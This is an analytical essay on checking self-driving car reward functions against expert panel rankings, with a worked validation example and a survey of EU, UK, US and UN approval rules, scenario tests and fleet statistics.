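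In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in set areas, on set routes and in car parks. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A footnote suggests an overall criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but manufacturers may justify another measure. A separate scheme limits most of these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift that limit, first for automated parking.

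Two provisions of the 2022 regulation relate indirectly to rewards. The manufacturer must provide evidence of how it arrived at the driving system's logic during development, and its hazard analysis must cover the system's decision-making. A learned reward shapes both the logic and the decisions, so a ranking check would be relevant to either provision, but neither requires one.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The UN's draft regulation used a similar safety standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

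The United States has no federal approval process for vehicles. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and some states require permits for driverless cars. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes continuing regulatory relief for manufacturers. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for comments on the UN's companion text, including how it might relate to future American rules. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the safety case among the possible chapters, but the comment period runs until July 2027.

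Voluntary standards give more help with the argument itself. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and includes clauses on weaknesses in planning algorithms and on criteria for the remaining risk (ISO, 2022). ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its training data. A developer could reasonably use a ranking check to look for the weaknesses these standards describe, but none of them requires it.

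### A claim that agreement can support

The top claim in a safety case is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car detects pedestrians, chooses suitable manoeuvres and stops safely after a fault. Agreement with experts belongs under the claim about manoeuvres, as evidence that the developer trained the car towards a suitable objective.

The claim has to specify the reward version, the outcomes and the conditions. The University of York's method for building safety cases for autonomous systems likewise starts with the operating context. The next table gives an example.

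| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On 10 km trips in this town, reward version 7 ranks the listed outcomes as the panel does, to the accuracy required for each type of pair, and tolerates at most one injury crash per million kilometres. |
| Assumptions | The panel includes the people whom the car puts at risk. The test scenes resemble the town's traffic. The recordings contain everything the reward reads. The developer trained the car on version 7 and added no other reward terms. |
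| Evidence | The validation record, with every failed pair |
| What would defeat it | A crash that the reward ranks above staying parked. A drive by the trained car that the reward scores highly and the panel rejects. A second panel that reverses the ranking. Proof that test scenes were in the training data. |

The fourth assumption is easy to break by accident. Developers often add shaping terms or a bonus for smooth steering late in training, and the car then learns from a reward that nobody has checked.

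Even if every assumption holds, the reward's agreement with this panel on these outcomes doesn't show that the car is safe. If a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians in its path each day and its cameras miss one in 100,000, it will fail to detect a pedestrian about once every ten days. A car can't brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected, even if its reward ranks hitting one below every other outcome.

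A developer who wants to use a reward's agreement with expert rankings as evidence that a car is safe would also have to show that the reward is right about outcomes outside the test, that training found a policy that scores well on the reward, and that the sensors, brakes and backup systems work. Finally, the developer would have to compare the car's crash rate with that of human drivers, which requires other data because rankings don't include crash rates.

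A car's safety also doesn't show that its reward is sound, because separate software might be blocking dangerous manoeuvres. The safety case should then rest on evidence about that software, and the developer shouldn't claim that the reward is sound.

### A worked validation record

The following record is for an invented reward. The tester wrote down these entries before computing any returns.

| Entry | Fixed in advance |
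|---|---|
| Reward | Version 7, undiscounted, as in training |
| Drives | Whole 10 km trips, each run until arrival, a crash or a fixed time limit |
| Scenes | 1,062, with one pair from each and none from the training data |
| Panel | Five driving instructors, five people who mostly walk or cycle, and five passengers. The majority decides, and the record keeps individual votes. |
| Second panel | Fifteen other people with the same mix, judging the same pairs |
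| Ties | Returns within 0.2 points count as equal. A tie only under the reward is an error. Pairs that the panel calls equal or can't compare go on a separate list. |
| Crash tolerance | At least 1,000,000 km per injury crash on every test trip |
| Attempts | One |

The tolerance comes from the panel's choices between gambles, but for fatal crashes a tester could start from the EU's suggested criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 30 km/h, that is one death per 300 million kilometres, or per 30 million trips of 10 km. If arriving earns 10 points and staying parked earns 0, a fatal crash would need a return of about −300 million for driving at that level of risk to score the same as staying parked. The criterion limits how often people die, while the return only sets the risk at which driving scores worse than staying parked, so meeting one doesn't guarantee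 meeting the other.

The panel ordered 1,000 pairs, called 40 equal and couldn't compare 22. The table gives the results for the ordered pairs, with a baseline that always picks the car with the lower final speed.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Required | Reward correct | Slower car | Second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash and parked car | 300 | No errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safe arrival and parked car | 100 | 95% correct | 100% | 0% | 99% |
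| Injury crash and minor crash | 200 | Error bound below 5% | 98.5% | 90% | 98% |
| Near-miss and safe arrival | 150 | 95% correct | 98% | 70% | 96% |
| Two ordinary drives | 250 | 80% correct | 82% | 55% | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | None | 94.9% | 72% | 95% |

With 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 1.0% for crash-and-parked pairs and 3.8% for pairs of crashes. The reward meets every requirement in the table and does about as well as the second panel.

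The baseline also ranks every crash-and-parked pair correctly, because the parked car is always slower. A reward that only penalized movement would therefore pass the most safety-critical row but fail the second, so the record needs both rows.

Version 7 fails because of its crash tolerance, despite an overall agreement of 94.9%. On the least strict test trip, the reward gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for a safe arrival and −120,000 for an injury crash. These values imply a tolerance of one injury crash per 120,000 km or so, roughly an eighth of the distance the tester required.

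If the developer chooses a new limit after seeing that result, the reward can't be said to have passed it. A limit of 100,000 km may then look reasonable to the developer, and it might be, since a million is a round number and the panel found tiny risks hard to judge. The honest course is to report the failure, argue for the new limit separately and test the next version against it.

The record should also list the largest gaps in return among the 40 pairs that the panel called equal. The 22 pairs that the panel couldn't compare may point to conflicts that the developer has to settle openly, such as between the interests of a passenger in a hurry and those of a cyclist.

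### Who should hold the test pairs

Someone other than the developer should hold the pairs, recruit the panel and count the attempts. In a type-approval system, this could be the technical service, which tests vehicles for the approval authority. In the United States, the developer would have to hire an independent laboratory.

Counting attempts matters because a bad reward can pass by luck. A reward that misorders 1% of crash pairs has about a 5% chance of ordering all 300 independent pairs correctly. If a developer submits ten such versions whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the record describes only the successful attempt, a reader couldn't tell that version from a good reward.

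Secrecy hinders repairs, since a developer can't fix a fault without knowing what it is. The holder could release the failed pairs, retire them from the test and replace them with new ones of the same type. Over several rounds the developer would still learn what kind of scenes to expect. This does little harm if the developer trains on a wide range of such scenes, and the holder can vary the roads and traffic to make narrow tuning less useful.

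The developer may also be unwilling to hand over the reward function. Under the European Commission's regulation, manufacturers keep confidential analysis on their own premises, open it to the authority for inspection, and retain it for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. A tester could similarly bring the pairs to the developer's site, run the reward function on them there, and leave with only the returns.

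A holder paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and an authority may not have staff who can judge a reward function. Publishing the protocol and the counts, but not the pairs, would at least let outsiders check the arithmetic.

### When to test again

Rerunning the check after a change often takes little work, because the panel's answers remain valid and a computer only has to calculate new returns. How much of the check needs repeating depends on what changed.

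| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Developer retrains the reward or changes a weight | All pairs and the crash tolerance, with some new scenes |
| Developer changes the discount or time step | All returns and the crash tolerance |
| New camera or detection software feeds the reward | All returns, computed from the new inputs |
| Service expands to freeways, snow or another city | New scenes, with a panel that includes people from the area |
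| Developer retrains only the policy | Ranking of the new car's own drives, plus tests of the car |
| A crash or complaint contradicts the ranking | New pairs based on the event, and possibly a new panel |

A developer who changes even a single weight has to repeat the whole test, as the failed reward in the example shows. To reach the required tolerance, the developer has to lower the return for an injury crash from −120,000 to about −1,000,000. If the reward is a neural network, retraining it to make this change may also alter its scores for near-misses and hard braking. Even in a hand-written formula, a much larger penalty could reverse the order of pairs in which a minor crash also includes a small injury term.

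Approval paperwork may not record a change to the reward. The EU regulation uses a software identification number for the driving system's approval-relevant software. A reward that the developer uses only in training is not installed in the car, which runs only the resulting policy. Some planners, such as Motional's TreeIRL, are exceptions because they run their learned scorer on the road. The validation record should therefore state which version of the reward produced each version of the policy.

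Regulators haven't settled how to treat frequent model updates. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" (summarised on GlobalAutoRegs) that would audit how a company handles data, model development, testing and changes. One stated aim is to avoid re-approving every updated model. A ranking check could be a standard step in such a system. A company might then judge its own retrained reward functions between audits, so it would be even more useful for an outside party to hold the test pairs.

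### Scenario tests and fleet statistics

Approval depends mainly on evidence about the car itself, and the ranking check is useful partly because it comes earlier.

| Evidence | When it is available | What it measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking check | Before training the car | Which outcomes the reward favours | Doesn't test the car |
| Scenario tests | After training | How the car handles chosen situations | Situations outside the tests |
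| Fleet statistics | After deployment | How often the car crashes | Too late for a first approval |

The EU regulation contains good examples of scenario tests. In a town, an automated car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in and the car is closing on it at 30 km/h, the car must avoid a collision when the time to collision is above 0.94 seconds and the other vehicle was visible early enough.

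These tests check sensing, planning and braking together, which no ranking can do, but they leave many choices open. For example, a car could reduce its speed by the required 20 km/h and then either stay in its lane or swerve towards a cyclist. The reward influences which of these it learns, and a ranking check can compare the two directly.

Fleet statistics measure what the public cares about most, and they can establish a reduction in injury crashes, which agreement scores cannot. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

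Death rates are harder to measure. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have caused about three over the same distance. Even if the fleet had caused none, that would be only moderate evidence of a lower death rate. The EU's suggested criterion of at most one death per ten million hours is even harder to confirm by driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to meet it with 95% confidence. That would take 1,500 cars, each driving 20 hours a day, 1,000 days.

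A developer seeking a first approval has no driverless miles on public roads, because collecting them requires permission. Test drives with a human supervisor help, but the supervisor prevents many of the crashes that the developer wants to count. Another company's record doesn't transfer, and neither does the developer's own record with older software if the new version drives differently.

Near-misses accumulate faster than crashes. A European Commission presentation from October 2026 used an American dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. A developer could track both measures during supervised testing and send the worst encounters to the panel.

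A specific fault can also go unnoticed in good fleet statistics. Suppose 5 of the 180 crashes in the example happened because the reward overrated one rare manoeuvre. Removing the fault would only change the headline figure from 82.0% to 82.5%. A check on the reward might have found the fault, but only if the tester had thought to include that manoeuvre.

### Should regulators inspect the objective?

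There is a good case for judging a car only by how it behaves, since two cars that drive identically are equally safe whatever their developers trained them to maximise. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), praises the UN rules for being technology-neutral. Requiring developers to submit a reward function would be hard to reconcile with that neutrality, because those who adjust the policy directly from preferences have no explicit reward to submit. The requirement would apply to only some companies, and might push developers towards methods that are harder to inspect.

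An authority that inspects reward functions could also reject good designs. In the Lunar Lander experiments, a minimum TAC of 0.8 would have excluded the default reward, whose agents landed every time, and allowed learned rewards that trained worse agents.

Behaviour tests cover only a small sample of situations, while the reward function influences what the car learns in all of them. Knox and colleagues found, by arithmetic alone, published reward functions that rank crashing above staying parked. A driving test would reveal this fault only in a situation where the car should refuse to set off, and a tester might never think to stage one.

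Some legal duties are also very hard to test on a track. Under the EU regulation, when a risk to life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics. It also may not prioritize its occupants' lives over those of people outside the vehicle. Track tests could cover few such dilemmas, but a tester can compute returns for many. If two simulated crashes differ only in the pedestrian's apparent age, a large difference in return suggests that the reward has learned a forbidden weighting. The law sets the right answer in this test, even if a panel would have preferred to save the younger person.

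The same applies to a reward that penalises injury to a passenger far more than an equal injury to a pedestrian, so manufacturers in the EU can't set that balance as they like.

Regulators already look beyond behaviour. Under the UN and EU rules, they assess the manufacturer's safety management and design process as well as the finished vehicle. They may take more interest in how the system works internally as more companies use a single neural network for the whole driving task. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group study such systems, citing their black-box nature and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Japan plans to identify the problems first, then discuss possible requirements and amend the rules if necessary, but its proposal doesn't include a check on reward functions.

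Requiring every developer to pass a ranking check seems premature, because agreement with expert rankings only loosely predicts how a car drives. Asking developers who have an explicit reward to disclose its known faults is easier to defend. A car that passes the check should still take every other test. A failure shouldn't automatically block approval, but it gives the authority something specific to investigate. For example, if the reward overrates using the shoulder to pass a queue, the authority can put the car behind a queue at a freeway exit and watch what it does.
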